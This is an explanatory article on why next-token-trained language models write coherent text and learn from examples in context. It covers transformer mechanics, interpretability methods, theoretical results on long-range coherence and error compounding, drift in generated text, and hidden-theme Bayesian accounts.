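# How language models produce coherent text and learn from examples in context

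## What does a language model do when it continues a text or picks up a task?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large models that run chat assistants process and generate text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, such a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling step picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In pretraining, the main stage of training, developers fit the model to an enormous body of human writing and score it only on how well it predicts the next token.

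This produces two abilities that the score does not measure directly. The model's text mostly holds together over sentences, and often over pages. A prompt with a few worked examples can also get the model to do a task, such as translation, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Some researchers explain these abilities by tracing circuits inside the network that continue patterns. Others describe the model as inferring a hidden theme behind the text, which then guides what comes next. These explanations conflict in places, but often they answer different questions.

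### Predicting one token at a time

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI with 175 billion weights, and put its tokens at about 0.7 of a word on average. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the tokens of a text. An autoregressive model, one that conditions each token on all the tokens before it, builds the probability of the whole text out of its separate predictions:

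p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts. So working from left to right loses nothing in principle, because a pattern that spans a whole document has to show up somewhere in the factors.

Training lowers the next-token loss, which is the average negative log probability of the tokens that actually came next:

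L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

If the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.61. The bracket is the log of the product above, so a lower loss on a text means the model gave the whole text a higher probability.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than overwrite it, what an early layer adds can stay available to later ones.

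Two sorts of component write to the stream. Feed-forward networks work on one position in isolation. Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a score for every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and forms the weighted sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a vector that the head computes from the stream at j. A linear map of this sum then goes into the stream at i. The scores depend on what the stream holds at both positions, so the same head can fetch from the previous word in one sentence and from a name forty tokens back in another. Attention is the only route by which earlier text reaches a later position. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, which makes 9,216 heads, and it reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

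After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one raw score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Whoever runs the model chooses how to select the next token. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach a total probability of p. Brown and colleagues drew some of their samples at temperature 1 with p = 0.9. For tasks with free-form answers, they used beam search instead, which tracks several candidate continuations (four in their case) and favors the most probable. The coherence of a text therefore depends partly on settings outside the network.

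### Coherence, near and far

Coherence means that later text agrees with earlier text in topic, in the people and things it is about, in its facts, in form, and in where it is heading. Text can have this at short range and lack it at long range:

> Marta locked the bakery and walked down to the harbour. The harbour was full of boats from Norway. Norway exports a great deal of salmon. Salmon is best when you cook it slowly, in butter.

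Each sentence follows acceptably from the one before, so the passage has local coherence. But it lacks global coherence, because Marta has disappeared from the story and nothing in the first sentence affects the last. A model that could see only one sentence back might write this passage. To do better, it needs some way to use distant text when choosing the current token, whether by looking back at the bakery or by carrying along a summary of the story.

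GPT-3 was already good at writing passages of moderate length. Brown and colleagues showed about 80 people a mix of real news articles and articles written by GPT-3, each around 200 words long. The readers told them apart 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A different group, shown articles from a deliberately bad model, managed 86%. With GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again near 52%. But this test measures whether people notice that a model wrote the text, which is a looser standard than coherence, and 500 words is not very long. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that GPT-3's samples sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves and began to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages.

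### Two senses of in-context learning

GPT-3 also made the phrase "in-context learning" famous. Brown and colleagues used it to mean that the prompt specifies a task through an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and the model then completes a new instance just by predicting what comes next. They called the setting zero-shot when the prompt contained only an instruction, one-shot when it contained one demonstration, and few-shot when it contained more, typically 10 to 100.

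"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether GPT-3 could recover common English words written with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". GPT-3 got 8.26% right with only an instruction, 45.4% with one example, and 67.2% with a hundred examples. Its weights were the same in all three conditions. Examples don't always help. On words spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed under 1% however many examples it had.

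Brown and colleagues left open whether this is learning. They thought the model probably did learn artificial tasks like this one on the spot, since it could hardly do them without examples and the training data was unlikely to contain such material, though they couldn't rule that out. The model must have learned translation in pretraining, so examples of translation only indicate which of its skills to use.

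An older way of measuring what context does relies on the fact that tokens late in a document are easier to predict than tokens near the start, because there is more text to go on. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned this into a score by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th and averaging over many texts. If the loss averages 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means that context improves the model's predictions more. The choice of 50 and 500 is fairly arbitrary, but they report that other positions lead to the same conclusions. They also note that the measure doesn't isolate any particular behaviour, since loss could fall a good deal just because the earlier tokens show that the text is a Portuguese recipe.

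So a result about falling loss need not carry over to learning tasks from examples, and papers that use "in-context learning" without further comment may mean either. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for treating the two as one family. Their definition depends on whether the best possible predictor with access to the whole context beats the best one that sees only the current item and its position. Wherever it does, they argue, training will produce some kind of in-context learning, and learning tasks from examples is a narrow case. One of their illustrations is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Working this out requires binding properties to things from this one sentence, which is somewhat similar to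 working out a rule from a list of pairs. *Nested Learning* (2025) takes a similarly wide view and criticizes formal work for tying the idea to transformers with a next-token objective, which the original definition did not require.

### A hidden theme

If the two senses belong together, one explanation might cover both, and coherence too. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes one. In its example, GPT-3 is given a prompt of three lines, "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and gives the highest probability to "Polish". In pretraining, a model is trained on many short biographies, which tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and it predicts these better if it infers early on that the text is a biography. The kind of document is a hidden theme, which the text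 never states but which stays fixed throughout and shapes every sentence. As the context grows, the probabilities of the possible themes (the posterior) shift towards those that fit. No ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but if the model can still infer the theme that the lines share, then "Polish" follows. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) counts anything from an author's style to the coefficients of a regression problem as a theme, provided that the context reveals something about it and that knowing it helps with prediction.

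### Three questions about one answer

Someone who asks why the model answers "Polish" may want to know what function it computes from prompts to probabilities, what procedure it uses to compute that function, or which components carry out the procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr drew this distinction for the study of brains in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, using bird flight as a comparison.

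| Question | Marr's level | Bird flight | The Marie Curie prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What function, and what would the ideal answer be? | Computational | Aerodynamics | How much probability "Polish" gets, and how much an ideal reader who weighed every possible theme would give it |
| By what procedure? | Algorithmic | Patterns of flapping and soaring | Perhaps a running tally of evidence for each theme, perhaps a comparison with the earlier lines |
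| In which components? | Implementation | Muscles, bones, feathers | Which heads, in which layers, carry the relevant information |

Answers at different levels need not conflict, because different procedures can compute the same function. One person might work out 17 × 24 by long multiplication and another by subtracting 17 from 17 × 25, and both would get 408. Likewise, "the model infers a theme" may be true of the output probabilities, while "these heads compare the current line with earlier ones" is true of how the model computes them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, sort the theories in the literature under reverse-engineered circuits, regression, gradient descent and Bayesian inference. These need not be rivals, since gradient descent is a procedure, a circuit is a set of components, and Bayesian inference, at least in its modest form, describes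 a function.

The levels do constrain each other, however. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "Marie Curie was", literal copying would produce "German" or "Indian", which followed "was" earlier in the prompt. Since "Polish" is nowhere in the prompt, either the heads do something more flexible than copying or other components supply the answer. We can know this without examining the network's internals.

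An account of the function alone can also lead to correct predictions. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who predicted that because next-token training rewards probable text, models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable string, even where probability should be irrelevant. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

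Ku and colleagues say that a Bayesian description is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the departures from it show what needs explaining at the other levels. GPT-4, for example, states probabilities for an event and for its opposite that systematically fail to sum to 1. Their advice seems right, but if every departure counts as "approximation", no result could ever be evidence against the Bayesian account. The account is worth using where it predicts something that a cruder one would not. The boundary between procedure and components is also blurry, as Ku and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody wrote the procedure down and it is recorded only in the weights.

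### Looking inside

Researchers rely on three methods to get from behaviour to mechanism: probing, ablation and activation patching.

Probing means training a separate classifier to predict some property from a model's internal vectors (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). For the Curie prompt, one could try to predict from the residual stream whether the examples concern nationality or something else. Success would show that a classifier can extract this information, but not that the model uses it, so *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts probing as evidence of association only. A large enough probe may also learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022).

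Ablation is a way of intervening in a model's computation, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines as setting an activation to zero or to an average value and then measuring how much performance drops. If ablating a head ruins the answer, the head was apparently necessary. However, *reward-lens* (2026) warns that the rest of the network may never receive a zero there in normal operation, so a drop can come from general damage. An average value is less disruptive. If performance doesn't drop, the head may still have contributed, because another head can compensate for its loss.

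Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run of the same model, which usually keeps the model's activations closer to normal. Suppose the clean prompt is the one with nationalities, and the corrupted prompt keeps the names but changes the task: "Albert Einstein was male", "Mahatma Gandhi was male", "Marie Curie was", which should yield "female". We run the model on both prompts, copy one activation from one run into the other (such as the output of a single head at the last position), and measure how much the gap between the logits of "Polish" and "female" changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from clean to corrupted tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore "Polish", while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary. If two heads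 carry the same information, corrupting only one of them changes little, but restoring only one may be enough to bring back "Polish".

Of the three methods, patching gives the most direct evidence about which components matter, but its results depend on the set-up. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) summarises warnings from earlier work that findings vary with the choice of prompts, the size of the patched piece and the measure of success. It also warns that a positive result is evidence that a component contributes, but not a full account of the algorithm. For instance, both prompts in the example above contain the same three names, so a head that only recognises "Marie Curie" would behave identically in the two runs, and patching it would have no effect, however much the answer depends on it.

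## Why does training on single tokens yield long coherent text?

In one sense the training was never about single tokens, since a lower next-token loss on a text means a higher probability for the whole of it. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, start from this equivalence. Write p for the distribution that real documents come from, q for the model's distribution, and L(q) for the model's average loss per token on documents of n tokens. Then

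n × L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of real documents, the total loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over real documents x. It measures the extra loss from using q in place of p, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Training can't change H(p), so anything that lowers the next-token loss also brings the model's distribution over whole documents closer to the real one. A model with the lowest possible loss would lose track of its characters exactly as often as human authors do.

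By the chain rule, the correct next-token probabilities always exist, but they may be infeasible to compute. Cao and Vempala consider the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can compose the sentence in any order can easily produce it by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that works from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. Nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two large random primes, and much of cryptography depends on there being none. If there is none, then for long enough numbers the output of any efficient autoregressive model differs from the real distribution by at least 0.99, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Ordinary writing has milder versions of this problem, such as a detective novel whose author chose the murderer before writing the clues.

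### What a limited checker can detect

Cao and Vempala therefore require less than a perfect match. They use a checker, called a distinguisher, that takes a prefix of a document and the k tokens after it, and outputs 1 or 0. For example, it might output 1 when a bracket never closes or a sum is wrong. Its advantage a is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over prefixes from real documents. If no checker up to a certain size has an advantage above ε, the model is ε-indistinguishable from real text over k tokens. The checker receives the whole prefix, so it can compare the next 20 tokens with a name that appeared 5,000 tokens earlier. This makes the definition a reasonable stand-in for coherence with distant text.

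The central lemma is that any checker with an advantage a can be used to build a better model. Multiplying the probability of the k-token blocks that the checker flags by e⁻ᵃ, then rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1, lowers the KL divergence by at least a²n/4k.

Suppose a model leaves a bracket open in 30% of its blocks and real text never does, so a = 0.3. The reweighting multiplies the probability of the flagged blocks by 0.74, which reduces the total probability to 0.922. Rescaling the total to 1 makes every real block 1/0.922 times as probable, a gain of 0.081 nats per block. (A nat is the unit of log probability with natural logarithms.) The lemma guarantees a gain of only a²/4, or 0.0225. Blocks that start at neighbouring positions overlap, so they can't all be reweighted at once. Cao and Vempala sort them into k sets of non-overlapping blocks and use the set with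 the largest advantage, which is why k appears in the denominator.

The improved model is still a next-token predictor, because the new block probabilities determine new token probabilities. It is only a little larger than the old model, because it adds just the checker and some memory for trying out continuations.

No one has to find the checker for this argument to work. It compares two networks, one slightly larger than the other, each trained to the lowest loss possible at its size. If a checker with an advantage above ε existed for the smaller network, building it in would cut the loss by more than ε²/4k per token, and the larger network would have to do at least as well. So if the larger network improves by less than that, no such checker exists. With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, the threshold is 0.01/80 = 0.000125 nats per token. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss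 of 10.8 nats, so at most about 87,000 improvements of that size are possible. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a range ten times as long as the number of possible improvements, so the first pair of networks differs by less than the threshold with a probability of at least 0.9.

The resulting network has size of order (k²/ε⁴)(ℓ + k), where ℓ is the size of the largest checker it has to satisfy. The length of the document doesn't appear in this expression. But a longer window k requires a larger network and lowers the threshold, which falls to 0.00000125 nats for k = 2,000.

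The theorem has serious gaps as an explanation of real language models. It applies to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward, not to transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss at each network size, but gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights in small steps, may not. The running time is a bigger problem, because the improved model tries every possible k-token continuation, and the bound on its time contains the factor (k2ᵏ) raised to a power of order k/ε². For k = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 21 million to a power in the thousands. Cao and Vempala think something like this is unavoidable for certain distributions, because of the factoring example. But a real transformer does a modest amount of computation per token, so the theorem shows what training pushes a network toward, not that a network of practical speed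 can reach it.

The source of the prefixes matters most for long texts. The guarantee covers the next k tokens after a prefix from a real document, but not the next k tokens after 5,000 that the model wrote itself. Cao and Vempala present their result as an answer to the problem of accumulating errors, and it does answer that problem within the k-token window. Whether the model drifts on its own output beyond that window needs a separate argument.

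### Why more context has to help

Cao and Vempala's theorem concerns the model's output. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, ask what low loss implies about the use of context, and their starting point is much simpler. Let h_ℓ be the average uncertainty (entropy) about token ℓ for an ideal predictor that has seen all the tokens before it. If the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position, then

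h_ℓ₊₁ ≤ h_ℓ

Forgetting the first token can't make an ideal predictor less uncertain on average, so token ℓ+1 is at least as predictable from all ℓ earlier tokens as from the last ℓ−1. By stationarity, the average uncertainty about a token given the previous ℓ−1 is the same at every position, so it equals h_ℓ, and therefore h_{ℓ+1} ≤ h_ℓ. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each position, and the loss at position ℓ can't go below h_ℓ. A model that reaches the minimum total loss must therefore match h_ℓ at every position ℓ, which it can't do if it ignores context that helps.

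Two histories belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities to every possible future, however long. An ideal predictor doesn't need to distinguish between them. Giving the same probabilities for the next token alone isn't enough. "Marta locked the bakery and" and "Marta locked the brewery and" might lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next word, but a predictor that treated them as the same would do worse a paragraph later, when someone smells bread. A next-token objective can therefore reward long memory, because the loss on later tokens depends on information that was useless when it first appeared.

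Riechers and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial sources whose rules they knew. For each source, they could compute the belief state after every token, meaning the probabilities an ideal reader would assign to the source's hidden states. They could then use these belief states to compute the exact loss curve of a perfect model.

| Source | Rule | How the ideal loss changes with context |
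| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased coin | Flips are independent | It doesn't |
| Golden Mean | Never two 1s in a row | Falls once, after the first token |
| Even process | An even number of 1s between any two 0s | Keeps falling, exponentially |
| Matching parentheses | Every bracket must close | Keeps falling, as a power of the position |

Small transformers converged to the predicted curves when trained on these sources, and also when trained on sequences of flips, each from one coin in a large bag of coins with different biases. For the coins, the predicted average excess loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats, which is 0.01 after 50 flips and 0.005 after 100. The inequality holds on average over texts from the source, but loss can still rise within a particular text. On flips of a fair coin, for example, the model's loss rises at first because the first few heads or tails suggest a bias that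 isn't there.

The identity of the coin is a simple example of a hidden theme. Another is the choice of book in an experiment where half the sequences mention "Mr. Dursley" and the other half "Mr. Wonka" between filler words. A trained transformer couldn't confidently predict the first name in a sequence, but it predicted every later one with near certainty. Riechers and colleagues associate this ability with induction heads, and the loss curve had a bump when the transformer acquired it during training. But a recurrent network, which can't contain induction heads, reached the same loss at each position and showed signs of a similar abrupt change during training. The source of the data determines how much context should help prediction, but networks can use that context through different mechanisms.

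Riechers and colleagues derive in-context learning only in the sense of falling loss on data like the training data, which is less than the paper's title suggests. They say that they leave out prompts unlike anything in training, and a list of invented word pairs may be such a prompt. Web text is also only roughly stationary, since documents have openings and endings. Within those limits, the result is hard to dispute, mostly because it relies on few assumptions.

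### Do errors compound?

Neither result covers a model continuing its own imperfect text. GPT-3 could already do this well enough to write 500-word news articles that readers couldn't tell from real ones. That conflicts with the best-known argument that such a model must accumulate errors, which comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, then a text of n tokens contains no error with probability (1−e)ⁿ. At e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens, 13% for 200 and 0.004% for 1,000.

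*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) spells out the assumptions. In its version, only one response is correct, and the model must reproduce it token for token. That suits a long multiplication, but in a story almost any departure from the original text is harmless. For a story, e therefore has to mean the probability of a token that spoils it, which is far smaller than the probability of failing to guess the author's next word. We can then learn little from the formula until someone measures e.

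Errors also differ in importance. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose splitting the n tokens into k key ones, which depend on distant context or on facts, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words mostly settle:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. For a text of n = 1,000 tokens, of which k = 90 are key, with an error rate of 0.01 on key tokens and 0.0001 on the others, the formula gives a 37% chance of no errors. If every token had an error rate of 0.01, the chance would be 0.004%. At 10,000 tokens with the same 9%, the formula gives only about 0.005%. To avoid exponential decay, k has to grow more slowly than n, or stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, since even a book relies on a limited number of decisions. But if the share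 of key tokens stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to n and the decay remains exponential. They call their model a synthesis rather than a derivation, and acknowledge that nobody has measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

More fundamentally, (1−e)ⁿ ignores how an error affects the tokens after it. During training, the model predicts each token from the real earlier tokens, a practice known as teacher forcing, but during generation it predicts from tokens it produced itself. LeCun's formula includes only the first of the two parts into which *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) divides the error at each step: the error the model would make after a correct prefix, and the change in its prediction because the prefix isn't correct.

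The second part can make things worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier failures raise the failure rate at step t to q(1+c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate after correct steps and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the rate at step 50 is 11%. These values are illustrative because the paper doesn't fit the model to data. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) provides some evidence for the effect. It found that two language models often got the last digit of a product wrong, but became more accurate and more confident when the earlier digits in their context were correct. The paper suggests that a language model that has written wrong digits may treat the text as one that contains wrong digits, and continue accordingly.

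It can also improve the output, when the model corrects an earlier mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the compounding argument more carefully, but measures the distance between two texts in a way that never lets later tokens undo an earlier error. That measure is appropriate when the output has to match a reference exactly, but not for a solution that has an error in line 3, corrects it in line 6 and ends with the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that as long as the model predicts well after correct prefixes, an outside program could check its steps and back up when one fails. So the formula doesn't show that long outputs must fail, but it leaves open how much real models drift.

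### Drift and loops

Models do drift when they generate long text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) compared a model's uncertainty when predicting real text with its uncertainty over long stretches of its own. For one well-known model of that year, the uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely next tokens on real text and 61.2 on its own. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured this position by position, using 5,000 generated samples and 5,000 human texts for each model and dataset. On human text, the loss stayed flat or fell slightly, as expected from the inequality for stationary sources. On the models' own text, the entropy rose steadily. A perfect model's output would be a fresh sample from the source and wouldn't show this rise, so the cause must be the models' imperfections feeding back through the context.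 For encyclopedia articles and stories, larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones.

This is the best evidence that something does compound. It also falls just outside Cao and Vempala's guarantee, which starts from real prefixes.

Lowering the temperature counteracts the drift, but the text is then sampled from a different distribution than the one training fitted, and it can get stuck in loops. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, had two small models write long continuations of the opening of *Moby-Dick*. At a temperature of 0.1, one of them kept repeating a sequence about something "in the act of devouring a man", then a whale, then a ship, then a man again. The loops disappeared at around 0.8. Between 0.7 and 1, related words kept appearing up to about 2,000 words apart, in a pattern like that of human writing, but the relation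 was lost at longer distances. At high temperatures the text decayed into gibberish.

Researchers were describing such loops by 2018, and Mikhaylovskiy's models were small and ran without top-p sampling, so this is weak evidence about today's large assistants. The loops still show that counting unlikely tokens would miss this kind of failure, because every token in a loop is a highly probable continuation of what came before.

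### When the first token depends on the last

Bachmann and Nagarajan's more original claim is that on some tasks training never produces a good next-token predictor. The discussion so far has assumed that it does, though the model may then make mistakes when continuing its own text. Their example is a star-shaped graph with d separate paths leading out from a center. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the center and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from center to goal. The easy way is to start at the goal, trace the only route back to the center, and write it in reverse.

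Teacher forcing instead rewards a shortcut. To predict the third node on the path, the model can take the second, which is part of its input during training, and find the connection that leads on from it. This works for every node except the first, where d connections lead outward and only the goal determines which is right. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first node still provides a training signal for looking ahead. That signal is weak because the model gets the node right only if every step of the backward trace is right. With 10 candidate operations for each of 5 steps, the model must find one combination among 100,000, with no credit for being close.

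The experiments confirmed this. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers (including a pretrained GPT-2) and Mamba, a network without attention, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training set perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, as if picking at random. When given a random first step, most models followed that path to its end nearly 100% of the time, wherever it led. Training on the reversed path, which starts at the goal, let even models trained from scratch solve the task. In another variant, the models had to produce the whole path from the prompt during training, without seeing the earlier answer tokens. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

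The model goes wrong at the very first step, so the failure doesn't come from errors building up. The task also isn't hard in the way factoring is, since the backward trace takes little compute and the same networks can learn it. A simple checker could tell whether a path ends at the goal, and with five paths, guessing the first node gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, on that token. A model with lower loss exists, but gradient descent fails to find it, which is a direct counterexample to the assumption in Cao and Vempala's theorem that training reaches the minimum.

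Malach (2023) proves in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that if the training data spells out every step of a computation, even a linear next-token predictor, one of the simplest kinds, can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no contradiction with their own result, because their task requires a chain of steps before the first token and the training data doesn't contain that chain. Most published writing also leaves out the planning that preceded it, such as a novelist's notes.

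Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories suffer for the same reason. Suppose a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author had to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model in training can learn to predict the resolution from the two parts before it, and may never learn that the conflict was written to fit the backstory. It would then generate conflicts arbitrarily and force endings onto them. They acknowledge that this is hard to test. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to a test, using small artificial tasks that have many right answers, such as finding a new connection in a network of facts. Next-token training led to too much memorization, while methods that predict several tokens at once gave more varied and original output. These are still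 toy tasks, and a large model trained on ordinary text may plan ahead anyway. Experiments on its internal activations could test whether it does.

### How coherent are long stories now?

*Lost in Stories* (2026) counts contradictions in long stories written by models and reports them per 10,000 words, so that models aren't penalized for writing more. Most models made a considerable number of these errors. GPT-5-Reasoning did best among those tested, but newer models have come out since the benchmark's release in March 2026. Models made more errors when writing a story from nothing than when continuing, expanding or completing an existing one. Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture would predict this, but so would the drift on self-written text, because a model that starts from nothing has only its own text to build on.

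The count also depends on what is used to find the errors. *ConWriter* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a system for keeping stories consistent. It follows the benchmark's practice of having another language model, o4-mini, find the errors, so the count leaves out any contradiction that o4-mini misses. *ConWriter* uses only 20 stories because generating and checking them is expensive.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a study by Ilinykh and others that scored stories by people and language models on five aspects of coherence. Models came close to people on some aspects, but the human stories had the highest combined score. The human stories were also much harder for language models to predict. Some of that difference is expected, since one model's writing tends to resemble another's. Still, if incoherence came only from too much randomness, the less coherent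 stories should have been harder to predict, not easier.

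## How would a hidden theme explain coherence and learning from examples?

A good predictor has to use distant text, and the hidden-theme account is one explanation of what it should take from that text. The account treats pretraining text as if every author chose a theme, such as a subject, a genre or a task, before writing the first word. The question is then how an ideal predictor of such text would behave.

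*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives the example of a text in which some people go to a bar, meet friends and order something. After "ordered a", "beer" is likely and "three course menu" isn't, although the last few words allow either. The paper models this by giving the document a hidden context, friends in a bar, which makes drinks more likely throughout, although one could also model it as a long-range effect of the word "bar".

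### Writing from a theme

Topic models are a simple version of the idea. In latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, a topic is a probability distribution over words. A document's theme is its mix of topics, say 70% baking and 30% harbours. To produce each word, the model picks a topic at random in those proportions, then picks a word from that topic. Word order plays no part in the model, so the output stays on its subject but its words are jumbled. The model therefore explains only why a text keeps to its topic, which is one part of coherence.

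A hidden Markov model adds order. At each step, the source produces a token from its current hidden state, then moves to the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current one. In a biography, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation. Xie and colleagues combine the two ideas by giving each document a theme, which is the table of probabilities for moving between states. Biographies might come from one table and recipes from another.

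Two things are then hidden: the theme, which stays fixed, and the state, which changes with every token. In the artificial data that Xie and colleagues built, the person a passage is about belongs to the state. A predictor that inferred only the theme could therefore produce a biography that switched from Einstein to Curie. To keep Marta in her story, the predictor must also infer the state.

### Predicting without knowing the theme

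Write θ for a theme. The next token occurs together with exactly one theme, so its probability is a sum over themes, and each term splits into two factors:

p(next | context) = Σ_θ p(next | θ, context) × p(θ | context)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. The first factor is the prediction of someone who knows the theme. The second is the posterior, which Bayes' rule gives as

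p(θ | context) ∝ p(θ) × p(context | θ)

where p(θ) is the prior, the share of documents with that theme. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to".)

Suppose two themes, recipe and travel article, start out equally likely, "salmon" is 4 times as probable in a recipe, and "harbour" is 20 times as probable in a travel article. After both words appear, the odds are 5 to 1 for the travel article. If "butter" has a probability of 0.01 in recipes and 0.0004 in travel articles, the predictor gives it a probability of (1/6) × 0.01 + (5/6) × 0.0004 = 0.002.

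If the sampling step picks "butter", the word joins the context and counts as evidence like any other. It is 25 times as probable in a recipe, so the odds shift to 5 to 1 in favor of a recipe, and recipe words become more likely. Generated text settles on a theme in this way, and which theme it settles on depends on chance in the early sampling. By the chain rule, the resulting texts have exactly the same distribution as if someone had drawn a theme first and then written from it. The hidden-theme explanation therefore accounts for coherence without a step at which the model chooses a theme.

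### Does an ideal predictor need to represent the theme?

The formula determines the right probabilities, but a predictor can compute them by any method. Consider an urn with one red and one black ball. We draw a ball, put it back along with another of the same colour, and repeat. After three reds, the urn holds four red balls and one black, so the chance of another red is 4/5. This procedure uses no hidden variable, but it gives every sequence of colours the same probability as flips of a coin with a hidden bias, chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For example, the urn produces red, red, black with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and averaging over the coin's possible biases also gives 1/12.

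A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its probability. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any exchangeable sequence that could go on forever has the same probabilities as one made by drawing a hidden variable once and then drawing every item independently given that variable. So any consistent predictor that ignores order behaves as if it were inferring a hidden theme, even if it only counts items.

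The words in a sentence are not exchangeable, because their order matters. The theorem fits the examples in a prompt better, since swapping the Einstein and Gandhi lines should make little difference to the answer about Curie. In 1980, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version for Markov chains, in which the order of neighbouring items matters but where a transition occurs in the sequence does not.

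Even if a model's predictions match the posterior predictive exactly, we can't tell from them whether the network represents the theme explicitly or just counts what it has seen.

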